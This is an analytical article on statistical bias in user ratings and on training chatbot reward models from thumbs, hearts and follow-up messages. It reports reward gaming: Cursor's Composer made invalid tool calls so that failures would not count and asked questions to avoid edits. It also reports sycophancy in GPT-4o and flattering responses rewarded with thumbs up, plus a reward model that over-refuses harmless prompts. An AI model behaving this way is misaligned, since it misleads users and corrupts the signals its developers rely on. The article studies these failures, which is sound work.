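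Real disagreement is harder to see in HelpSteer2 because Wang and colleagues removed much of it. They gave each response to at least three annotators, kept the three scores that agreed most, and then dropped the samples whose remaining scores still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total. Agreement on helpfulness (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 over the whole process, partly because of clearer guidelines. They acknowledge that annotators can differ because of taste rather than mistakes. Testing for disagreement therefore requires the scores from before such filtering.

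Graded comparisons need a different reading because disagreement can produce scores in the middle of the scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated how much better one response was than another, from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could not choose 0, yet the published labels have a single peak there. The 0 labels, which make up 22% of the samples, come from averaging and rounding votes that point in opposite directions, such as −1, −1 and 1, so part of the peak reflects mild disagreement rather than moderation.

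*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports peaks near −2 and 2 for general, science and programming prompts, and one peak near 0 for prompts in languages other than English. The order of the two responses is more or less arbitrary, so two matching peaks show only that annotators typically called one response "better" rather than "slightly better", not that the annotators split into two camps.

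Even so, the contrast between the subsets is puzzling, and neither of the two explanations Wang and colleagues suggest is enough on its own. The first is that Scale AI, an annotation company, may have trained its workers to give stronger judgments than workers at the company that handled the multilingual prompts. But Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels have a single peak. The second is that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, an older collection. But the programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their labels have two peaks. Both explanations could still be partly right, and Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects.

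Some popular datasets, such as *UltraFeedback* (2023), contain no human scores. GPT-4 scored its 255,864 responses on four criteria (*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, 2025). The kind of selection found on review sites can't occur there, because GPT-4 scored whatever the researchers gave it. But models can still use a scale differently from people. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected scores from 1 to 7 for the same responses from people and from GPT-3.5. Both gave about 80% of responses more than a 4, but people often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5 did so less than 5% of the time and mostly chose 5 or 6. Because the responses were the same, their quality can't explain why the scores were distributed differently.

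### Five tests

Each test below separates at least two of the causes. The last column covers both real differences in quality, where raters agree about which responses are extreme, and real disagreement, where they don't.

| Test | Selection | Scale use | Real differences or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the scores by rater | People who seldom rate are the most extreme, and the contrast fades when everyone rates assigned responses | Some raters use both ends far more than others, even on assigned responses | Raters use the ends about equally often on assigned responses, though perhaps for different ones |
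| Compare volunteered with solicited scores | The middle fills in when nearly everyone answers | The shape stays the same | The shape stays the same |
| Have raters re-score responses | Scores stay similar, because the missing people are still missing | Extreme scores spread out on a finer scale, or flip between the ends | Extreme scores stay extreme on any scale |
| Have many raters score one response | The pile-up disappears when raters are assigned | The pile-up shrinks after adjusting for each rater's cut points | With disagreement, two camps remain; with a real difference in quality, nearly everyone is at the same end |
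| Compare response rates across topics | Topics where moderate users seldom respond have more extreme scores | Extremeness is unrelated to the response rate | Extremeness varies by topic but not with the response rate |

**Splitting by rater** needs no new data if the file records who gave each score. The developer counts how often each person uses an end point. More elaborate measures are probably unnecessary, because *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures* compares five measures on 6,146 people from 36 countries and finds that the simple count did slightly better than the others. *Measuring Extreme Response Style* recommends counting over items that are uncorrelated and that attract extreme answers equally often. Otherwise, a rater who happened to receive the worst responses could look like someone with narrow cut points.

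A rater's share of end scores is unreliable when it comes from few responses. Over 30 responses, a rater who uses the ends half the time will typically land about nine percentage points above or below 50%, so the difference between 40% and 60% may be luck. It also helps to count the two ends separately, because a rater who overuses only the top is probably just generous. Narrow cut points would raise the share of both the lowest and highest scores, and Mõttus and colleagues found that students who gave more of one also gave more of the other.

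The developer shouldn't discard raters just for giving extreme scores. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, people with higher emotional intelligence chose the ends of the scale more often because they recognized which answers were clearly right or wrong. An expert annotator might likewise give the lowest score to a response that contains a serious error. Including a few responses of known quality would help the developer distinguish expertise from a habit of choosing the ends.

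**Comparing volunteered with solicited scores** is the most direct test for selection. The experiment with one CD and the Yahoo music study both made this comparison. A chatbot developer could pick conversations at random, ask those users for a score, and compare their scores with those left unprompted. The question, the scale and the position on the screen should be the same, or the effect of a difference in format could be mistaken for selection. Most of the users asked also have to answer, because if only one in ten does, the solicited scores are subject to selection too.

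**Re-scoring** works best when the rater can't remember the first score. Re-scoring on the same scale mainly measures noise. If the noise is independent each time, the rater with narrow cut points in the earlier example would switch between a 1 and a 5 on about 20% of repeat ratings, and the rater with wide ones on less than 1%. But a rater who gives the same response a 5 every time may have narrow cut points or may like it very much, so the second round should also use a finer scale or a comparison. Raters can often see a difference between responses they scored equally. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal.

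Liang and colleagues tried a version of this test in which an expert re-scored 50 Alexa conversations that users had rated five. The expert gave 27 of them a four or less. This fits the idea that users give fives too easily, but it exaggerates the problem, because some conversations chosen for their top scores will have got them by luck, and a second score can only be the same or lower. The expert should also have re-scored conversations with ones, twos and threes. The researchers' other check was better in this respect. Experts compared about 400 pairs of conversations and disagreed with the order of the users' ratings in about a third of them. They disagreed on 45% of pairs whose ratings differed by one point but only 16% of pairs whose ratings differed by four, so the extreme scores did contain real information.

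**Having many raters score one response** is the best way to find real disagreement, but the histogram can mislead at a glance. Suppose two groups each rate one response. Everyone in the first group is neutral about it (s = 0) and has the narrow cut points. Everyone in the second group has the wide cut points, and half of them like the response (s = 3) while half dislike it (s = −3).

| Score | Neutral raters with narrow cut points | Divided raters with wide cut points |
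|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 35% | 25% |

The group without any disagreement looks more divided, but asking the same raters to score the responses again would reveal the difference. A neutral rater who gave a 5 the first time is as likely to give a 1 as a 5 the second time, while a rater from the divided group who gave a 5 has about an 88% chance of giving a 4 or 5 again. Real camps of raters should also reappear on similar responses. If the raters who disliked one long answer also dislike the next one, they probably disagree with the others about length.

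This test could follow the study by Mõttus and colleagues, in which every student rated the same 30 descriptions of fictional people. A developer could give all annotators a common set of responses ranging from terrible to excellent, estimate each person's cut points from their ratings, and check how much of the pile-up remains after adjusting for them. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on a seven-point scale. This is a useful benchmark, but it combines the effects of noise, cut points and taste, so the common set has to be large enough to separate them.

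**Comparing response rates across topics** requires a log of every response users saw, including unrated ones. Suppose 20% of users have extreme opinions on both legal questions and recipes, and 10% of those users leave a score on either topic. Among everyone else, 2% leave a score for a legal answer and 8% for a recipe. Users then rate 3.6% of legal answers and 8.4% of recipes. Extreme scores make up 56% of the ratings for legal answers and 24% of those for recipes, even though the same share of users has extreme opinions on each topic.

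This is the weakest of the five tests. Legal answers may really be better or worse than recipes, and a low response rate doesn't skew the scores if moderate and extreme users are equally unlikely to respond. The evidence would be stronger if the developer made it easier to respond for a random half of users within each topic. If that half gave less extreme scores than the other half, selection would be the likely reason.

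A developer can start with the rater and topic splits, because the data for them may already exist. One new study can then cover much of the rest. For example, 50 raters could each score the same 40 responses, drawn at random from the product's logs, and later re-score ten of them, giving 2,500 scores. For a fair comparison with volunteered scores, the raters should be users of the product, since contractors might have different standards.

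The results also show roughly how much each cause matters. Suppose 60% of volunteered scores are at the ends of the scale, the figure falls to 45% when the developer assigns the raters, and it would fall to 35% if everyone also had average cut points. Selection would then account for about 15 percentage points of the pile-up and scale use for about 10. The remaining 35 points would reflect the responses themselves, honest differences between people, and noise.

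## What reward models learn from thumbs and reactions

Several companies have trained chatbots on feedback that users chose to leave, and some have published the results. This feedback is unrepresentative because it comes from atypical users at atypical moments. People also sometimes approve of responses that are bad for them, which would still be a problem if every user rated every response.

### Counting silence as a zero

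Users of Meta's AI assistant can press and hold a message to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages get one. Users of Google's coding assistant Cider Chat left a thumbs up or down on only about 0.6% of its responses, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

The Meta researchers trained a classifier to predict hearts from a response and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They labeled a response 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't, so a response that a user liked but didn't heart got the same label as one the user hated. Because hearts are rare, the researchers raised their share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every response, so it shouldn't change which responses score highest.

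The classifier's target is the product of two probabilities:

P(heart) = P(user loves the response) × P(user leaves a heart, given that they love it)

The second factor, the response rate, depends on the situation. Suppose 60% of users love a clarifying question early in a conversation, but only one in 2,000 of them leaves a heart, because the rest are busy answering it. Suppose 40% love a warm farewell, and one in 200 of them leaves a heart. The question gets hearts 0.03% of the time and the farewell 0.2%. A classifier that predicted hearts perfectly would score the farewell almost seven times as high, although fewer people love it.

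Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These correlations may arise simply because people who already like the product give more hearts.

The classifier predicted hearts very well. A response with a heart outscored one without 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts users left. But the classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalized the chatbot for refusing requests that should have been refused.

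### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used weights of 0.7 for a helpfulness reward and 0.3 for a safety reward, both learned from expert annotators' comparisons, and differed only in the weight on hearts. For each prompt, the training procedure sampled four responses, kept the one with the highest reward and updated the policy toward it, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

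| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, relative to baseline | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain (95% confidence interval roughly 19 to 37%) amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The interval for the moderate version is 0.7 to 19%, so its gain may be very small.

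Helpfulness, as scored by a reward model rather than by users, fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because adding a constant to every score would change them without changing how the responses compare. The difference in scores is more informative. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline response to an aggressive one about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

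The farewells are the clearest sign of reward misspecification. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. A satisfied user who is about to leave causes both the goodbye and the heart, but the policy can say goodbye even when the user is neither satisfied nor leaving. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and the high-scoring response was that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

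Still, the goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2% more of its responses. Even if each goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, that would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the other 26 points probably came from tone. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some users may have been better off with a warmer chatbot, but others may have wanted a plainer answer and left no heart either way. We can't tell how many from the heart count.

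The crudeness of yes-or-no feedback seems to be a smaller problem. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one response from each pair, and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than one trained on the full pairs. But every response in that test had a deliberate label, so the test leaves out the bias from users deciding when to react.

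### How feedback depends on the moment

A second team at Meta decided against using thumbs as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained separate models to predict several user signals, including thumbs, hearts and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for thumbs up and continued chatting agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. But the team found four biases that made it unsafe to optimize for the predicted signals.

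Users often leave early clarifying questions unrated and rate the final answer instead, so a reward model trained on thumbs favors long answers over questions. Users also give thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model favors flattery and farewells. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict thumbs by recognizing the use without judging the response. It also relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

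The timing biases threaten the policy more directly because they change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. A bonus that depends only on the topic or the user's earlier mood is the same for both responses, so it cancels out at the optimum. But it makes the reward model look better than it is, because accuracy on held-out thumbs can be high even if the model has learned little about quality. The bonus may not cancel if the model infers the topic partly from the response, because a flirtatious response to an ordinary question could then get the same bonus as a romantic role-play.

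The team's worst release was version 12. Before each release, the researchers measured how often their reward models scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from staff and contractors. Its emoji use had also spiked. In a seven-day test with real users, the share of periods in which people used the characters rose by 0.05%, and the amount of use among active users fell by 2.9%. For version 11, the same measures had risen by 4.5% and 18.2%.

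Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, saying that training pushed the policy toward responses the reward model could not judge reliably. They do not report that version 12 trained directly on thumbs, so it does not test thumbs as a reward. They still cite it, along with the four biases, as a reason for their later approach. They now use the models of thumbs up and continuing only as extra scores when ranking sampled responses to choose fine-tuning examples. They also aim to keep the reward model's win rate near 60% and always below 65%.

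Ranking samples limits the damage a bad score can do. If 1% of a policy's responses contain a farewell, choosing the best of four samples can raise that share to at most 4%, because at least one of the four must contain a farewell. Direct training against the reward has no such fixed limit. But the 4% limit applies to one round of selection, and repeated rounds can compound the increase. The Love experiment also chose the best of four, over thousands of steps, and "bye" became almost four times as common. Giving thumbs a minor role in the ranking may therefore matter as much as the ranking itself.

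Changing the reward model will not remove every unwanted behavior. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model during training, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

A policy can also influence which of its responses get feedback. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how programmers respond to its work, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.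 Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it hadn't written. The researchers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

Training on thumbs discouraged clarifying questions at Meta, because a question that got no positive reaction scored lower than an answer that might get one. Cursor's reward encouraged too many questions, because asking one carried no penalty and making an edit might. Developers therefore have to decide how to score a missing reaction, and then watch for responses that draw fewer reactions.

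With these repairs, training on live feedback helped. In Cursor's tests, programmers kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

### When people like what is bad for them

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

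Thumbs were only part of the cause, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs up and down. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI did not describe an experiment that removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs.

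A new reward signal can make a policy worse by rewarding a fault, or just by taking weight from a signal that was preventing one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference policy gives honest and flattering answers equally often, β is 0.2, and the primary reward scores the honest answer 1 point higher. The optimal policy then flatters 0.7% of the time. If the developer moves 30% of the weight to a thumbs reward that scores both answers equally, the honest answer's lead shrinks to 0.7 points and flattery rises to 3%. If the thumbs reward instead scores flattery 1 point higher, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points and flattery rises to 12%.

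OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The A/B tests measure thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users enjoy flattery, a reward based on thumbs and a test based on thumbs will both overrate flattering responses. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and launched based on the user data. It later said it would block a launch over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

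Anthropic has since found a similar pattern in its own thumbs data. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an AI classifier on more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated, flagging those that could distort a person's beliefs or in which the person handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. Some responses confirmed stories of persecution, for example, and others wrote a user's romantic messages word for word. In ordinary traffic, the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But rated conversations with a moderate or severe flag had a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation.

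The share stayed above average even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was far below average when they had acted on the AI's decisions in ways that went against their own values, and these conversations often included signs of regret. This makes sense if people mark down harm that they notice, since someone who believes a false story has no reason to complain about it.

The study also shows that the two faults are hard to separate in practice. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations differ from general traffic, so people who felt harmed may have been more or less likely to leave a rating. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same user would have rated a different response. The pattern did appear in every subject area, so generous ratings from people who ask about relationships don't fully explain it.

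A reward model doesn't have to copy this bias in full. Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, to choose the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite the harmful behavior. Selecting responses this way didn't make the behavior much more or less common. The reward model was therefore better than raw thumbs ratings, but it didn't correct the behavior.

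A harmful reward can look beneficial, as a study of the mental health chatbot Ash showed in September 2026. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors, such as agreeing, gaining an insight or returning within some number of days. In simulated conversations, they then used different mixtures of these predictions to choose the best of four responses. Choosing by predicted user agreement alone achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention that a mixture of 26 signals did. But simulated users wrote 2.4 fewer words per message, compared with 0.3 fewer under the mixture.

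Users also expressed less distress when the reward was agreement. Zhu and colleagues think these users were disclosing less rather than feeling better, so a developer could mistake the drop for a success. Rewarding long messages didn't solve the problem, because it drew out rumination and raised distress.

The researchers trained a policy on the 26-signal mixture and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 real users per group. The policy raised next-day retention by 2.15 percentage points and day-seven retention by 2.60. For safety reasons, they never gave real users the version that rewarded agreement alone, so the evidence that it suppresses disclosure comes only from simulation. Retention is an imperfect measure of benefit, and the team could not measure changes in depression symptoms at this scale.

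### What users write next

Users also give feedback in their next message, for example by pointing out a mistake. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, and had a language model classify them. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests.

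In this channel, complaints outnumber praise 17 to one, while a heart can only express praise, so the same chatbot could look terrible by one measure and excellent by the other. A simple average of the feedback received is therefore a poor estimate of quality. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) found that this average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points in simulated thumbs data.

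Peng and colleagues trained a reward model called WildReward on this written feedback. The labeling model sorted messages into explicit rejection, correction of an error, engaged follow-up and explicit satisfaction, and they dropped most of the neutral ones. To make up for the shortage of praise, they counted engaged follow-ups as mildly positive. They also relabeled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the user had praised the chatbot within two turns on a similar subject. The final dataset had 186,000 examples.

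Users often complained when the chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. The researchers corrected 572 of these cases, about 0.3% of the data. They then tested a four-billion-parameter version of the reward model on pairs of responses in which the refusal was the right choice. Its accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 28.5% when trained without the correction. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the uncorrected model had learned to score the unsafe answer higher.

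But the correction lowered accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrected model wrongly preferred a refusal on more than a quarter of these prompts. Accuracy averaged over the two tests still rose from about 63% to 81%. A few hundred labels apparently made the model favor refusals more in general.

Meta had less success with the same problem. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the refusal examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. The filter may have helped so little because Meta's data contained few explicit complaints to correct. The bias came from refusals that got no heart, and almost all responses get none.

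Despite these problems, user feedback can train a competitive reward model. Peng and colleagues compared an eight-billion-parameter WildReward with eight conventional reward models, some of them much larger. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one with a more appealing style, WildReward scored 69.7% and the best of the other models scored 62.8%. It also came first on a test of choosing correct answers. It ranked in the middle at predicting human preferences and behind seven of the eight on the older RewardBench.

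Training Llama 3.1 8B with WildReward as the reward model raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised it to 60.4. Among datasets of the same size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models.

A capable language model interpreted every message and decided which complaints about refusals were unfair, so WildReward's success probably comes partly from learning that model's judgment as well as the users'. WildReward also discards most cases where users gave no feedback, while Meta's classifier counted them as zeros. This may be one reason WildReward rewards correctness better.

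Unlike thumbs, written complaints also often explain what went wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted negative feedback from real conversations and asked a language model whether the feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% of it should. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not found a fault in the recipe. A thumbs down from that person would look the same as one from someone who got a bad recipe, and a reward model would learn from both.

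They then had models revise responses with and without the relevant complaints. On 1,000 real cases, a larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the complaint and 26% without it. An AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers on these cases. It agreed well with them on responses in which the researchers had planted errors, so those results are more reliable. On those responses, the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

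AI judges often missed the improvement when they weren't told about the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that the larger model had fixed only when given feedback, and showed a judge the revisions made with and without it. The judge preferred the corrected response 55% of the time. A developer who replaces users with AI judges would avoid the problem of who chooses to react, but would also miss some of the mistakes that only users notice.

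## Correcting for who chose to give feedback

Weighting scores to correct for selection takes less effort than collecting scores from users who gave no feedback, because it uses feedback that already exists. But it requires the response rates, which usually can't be determined from volunteered feedback.

### Weighting scores by the response rate

Inverse-probability weighting counts each score as 1/p people, where p is the response rate among people with that opinion. In the earlier example of items A and B, only 1% of the people who would give a three posted, so each posted three counts as 100 people.

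| Stars | Response rate | Weight | A, posted | A, weighted | B, posted | B, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 2 | 2% | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 3 | 1% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 2% | 50 | 170 | 8,500 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 15% | 6.7 | 75 | 500 | 450 | 3,000 |
| Mean | | | about 4.25 | 3.95 | 4.35 | 3.55 |

The weighted counts match the true numbers of users, so the means return to 3.95 and 3.55, and A is ahead again.

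Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply two versions of this calculation to recommender systems. If N users saw an item, and s and p are the score and response rate of each person who posted, the estimates are

Σ(s/p) / N and Σ(s/p) / Σ(1/p)

The second version is called self-normalized because it divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of users. The two versions agree when the response rates are correct, as they are in the table.

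If the developer thinks that people who would give a five submit a rating 10% of the time, when the true rate is 15%, each five counts as 10 people instead of 6.7. The self-normalized means are then about 3.98 for A and 3.74 for B, so A still leads, but by 0.24 instead of 0.40. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy would choose A about 91% of the time instead of 98%. The first version does worse, giving 4.08 for A and 4.30 for B, which puts B ahead.

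The weights add up to 10,250 for A and 11,500 for B, although each item had 10,000 users, so something is wrong with the assumed rates. A developer who logs how many people saw each response can run this check, but passing it doesn't prove that the rates are right, because errors in different rates can cancel. Another advantage of the self-normalized version is that it depends only on relative rates, so the estimate doesn't change if every assumed rate is twice the true one.

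Weighting makes an estimate noisier because a few scores carry much of the weight. Threes are 5% of B's posted scores but 30% of its weighted total. By a standard variance calculation, B's 600 weighted scores estimate its mean about as precisely as 400 scores from randomly chosen users would. Deliberately overestimating the smallest response rates limits the largest weights but adds some bias, a tradeoff that Schnabel and colleagues' error bound suggests can be worthwhile.

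Weighting cannot recover the ratings of people who never respond. In the Yahoo radio survey by Marlin and colleagues, about 7% of listeners said they never rated songs they hated, and 2% said they never rated songs they felt neutral about. Weighting uses other listeners' ratings in place of the missing ones, which works only if the two groups have similar tastes.

A chatbot response usually reaches one user, so there is no set of scores to average. The developer can put the weight in the training loss instead:

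(r(x, y) − s)² / p

The reward model then tries harder to fit the kinds of scores that selection made rare. Schnabel and colleagues trained their recommender this way.

Selection also distorts tests of a model's accuracy. Schnabel and colleagues built a dataset of film ratings in which they knew every rating, then hid about 95% of them. For each star below four, a rating was a quarter as likely to stay visible. They compared two faulty predictors, one that predicted five stars for some one-star films and another that did so for the same number of four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. On the visible ratings, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the much worse predictor looked better. Weighting the visible ratings recovered the true errors almost exactly. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out volunteered scores could be misled in the same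 way.

### How selection changes thumbs

For thumbs, the effect of selection has a simple formula. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied with a response, a the response rate of satisfied users, and b the response rate of dissatisfied users. Assume that satisfied users who respond always give a thumbs up and dissatisfied ones always give a thumbs down. Thumbs up then arrive at the rate qa and thumbs down at the rate (1 − q)b, so

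log(thumbs up / thumbs down) = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(a / b)

The observed log-odds of satisfaction equal the true log-odds plus the logarithm of the ratio of satisfied users' response rate to dissatisfied users' response rate. This result is derived rather than measured, and it holds whatever makes the two groups respond at different rates. If 80% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond, the observed odds are 1 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and only half of the ratings are thumbs up.

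That error of 30 percentage points may not harm the policy. Suppose the developer trains a classifier on the rated responses and uses its log-odds of a thumbs up as the reward. If a/b depends only on the prompt, every response to that prompt gets the same bonus or penalty, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

Using the probability of a thumbs up as the reward doesn't have this advantage. If two responses satisfy 90% and 80% of users, and dissatisfied users are four times as likely to give feedback, the shares of thumbs up are 69% and 50%. The gap grows from 10 points to 19, while the gap in log-odds stays at 0.81.

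The policy does change if a/b depends on the response. An apologetic style might make dissatisfied users half as likely to complain without making any more users satisfied. That doubles a/b and raises the style's reward by log 2, or about 0.69, even though the responses are no better. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the apologetic response by 2^(1/β). If the reference policy produces it and an equally good plain response equally often, its share rises from 50% to 80% when β is 0.5 and to 99.9% when β is 0.1.

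How the developer treats silent users also matters. Suppose a style makes everyone twice as likely to respond, whether or not they are satisfied. A reward model trained only on thumbs is unaffected, because a/b stays the same. A model that counts silence as a zero, as Meta's heart classifier did, adds about 0.69 to the style's log-odds, because twice as many satisfied users now react. Leaving out silent users is therefore safer in this respect, but the developer still needs to know how a/b varies between responses to the same prompt.

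### Why thumbs can't reveal the response rates

Suppose 1,000 conversations about one topic produce 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. Each row below predicts exactly those counts.

| Satisfied users | Response rate if satisfied | Response rate if dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 6.25% | 25% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 100% |

The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range, because 10,000 conversations with 500 thumbs of each kind are consistent with the same rows. Statisticians say the share isn't identified, because there are two known quantities (the numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down) and three unknown ones.

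Morandi and Viswanathan, at Cisco, show how much the missing information matters in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback and counted a response as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They used a clustering program to sort the prompts into 18 topics and dropped about half of the responses, which the program couldn't place. They then simulated users giving a thumbs up or thumbs down. In each topic, satisfied users gave feedback 2 to 12% of the time, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to give it.

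The true share of satisfactory responses was 62.5%. The table compares five ways to estimate it from the thumbs.

| Method | Assumption about response rates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The same for everyone | 26.2% |
| Weighting by topic | Vary by topic but not by satisfaction | 37.9% |
| Shared rates | Vary by satisfaction but not by topic | 84.7% |
| Separate rates, weak priors | Vary by both, with little assumed about their size | 30.0% |
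| Separate rates, informative priors | Vary by both, with typical values assumed | 54.8% |

Weighting by topic corrects for topics that attract unusually many ratings. It can't correct for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic, which was most of the problem here. Assuming that response rates are the same across topics makes the share identifiable, since 18 topics give 36 counts and the model has only 20 unknowns. But that assumption was false in this simulation, and the estimate was 22 points too high.

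The last method works best because its priors add information. A prior is a probability distribution describing an analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users typically respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are typically about 2.5 times as likely to respond. They made no such assumption about the share of satisfied users. Without informative priors, nothing in the model favored one row of the earlier table over another, and its estimate was almost as bad as the plain average.

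The test was favorable, though, because the simulated response rates of satisfied users were spread evenly from 2% to 12%, averaging 7%, exactly where the prior was centered. A real developer has to estimate this average. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half of users are satisfied. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down, satisfied users must then respond about 10% of the time, and dissatisfied users must be twice as likely to respond.

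This recipe is close to circular. If satisfied users respond 10% of the time and 5% of conversations get a thumbs up, then 50% of users are satisfied, which was the starting assumption. The same happens with any counts. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their priors are wide enough to allow for a poor guess. That makes the reported uncertainty more realistic, but the thumbs still can't determine which value in the range is right. The 95% interval around the 54.8% estimate ran from 37.6% to 72.0%. In 50 further simulations, the intervals always contained the true share of satisfied users, but they were typically about 40 percentage points wide.

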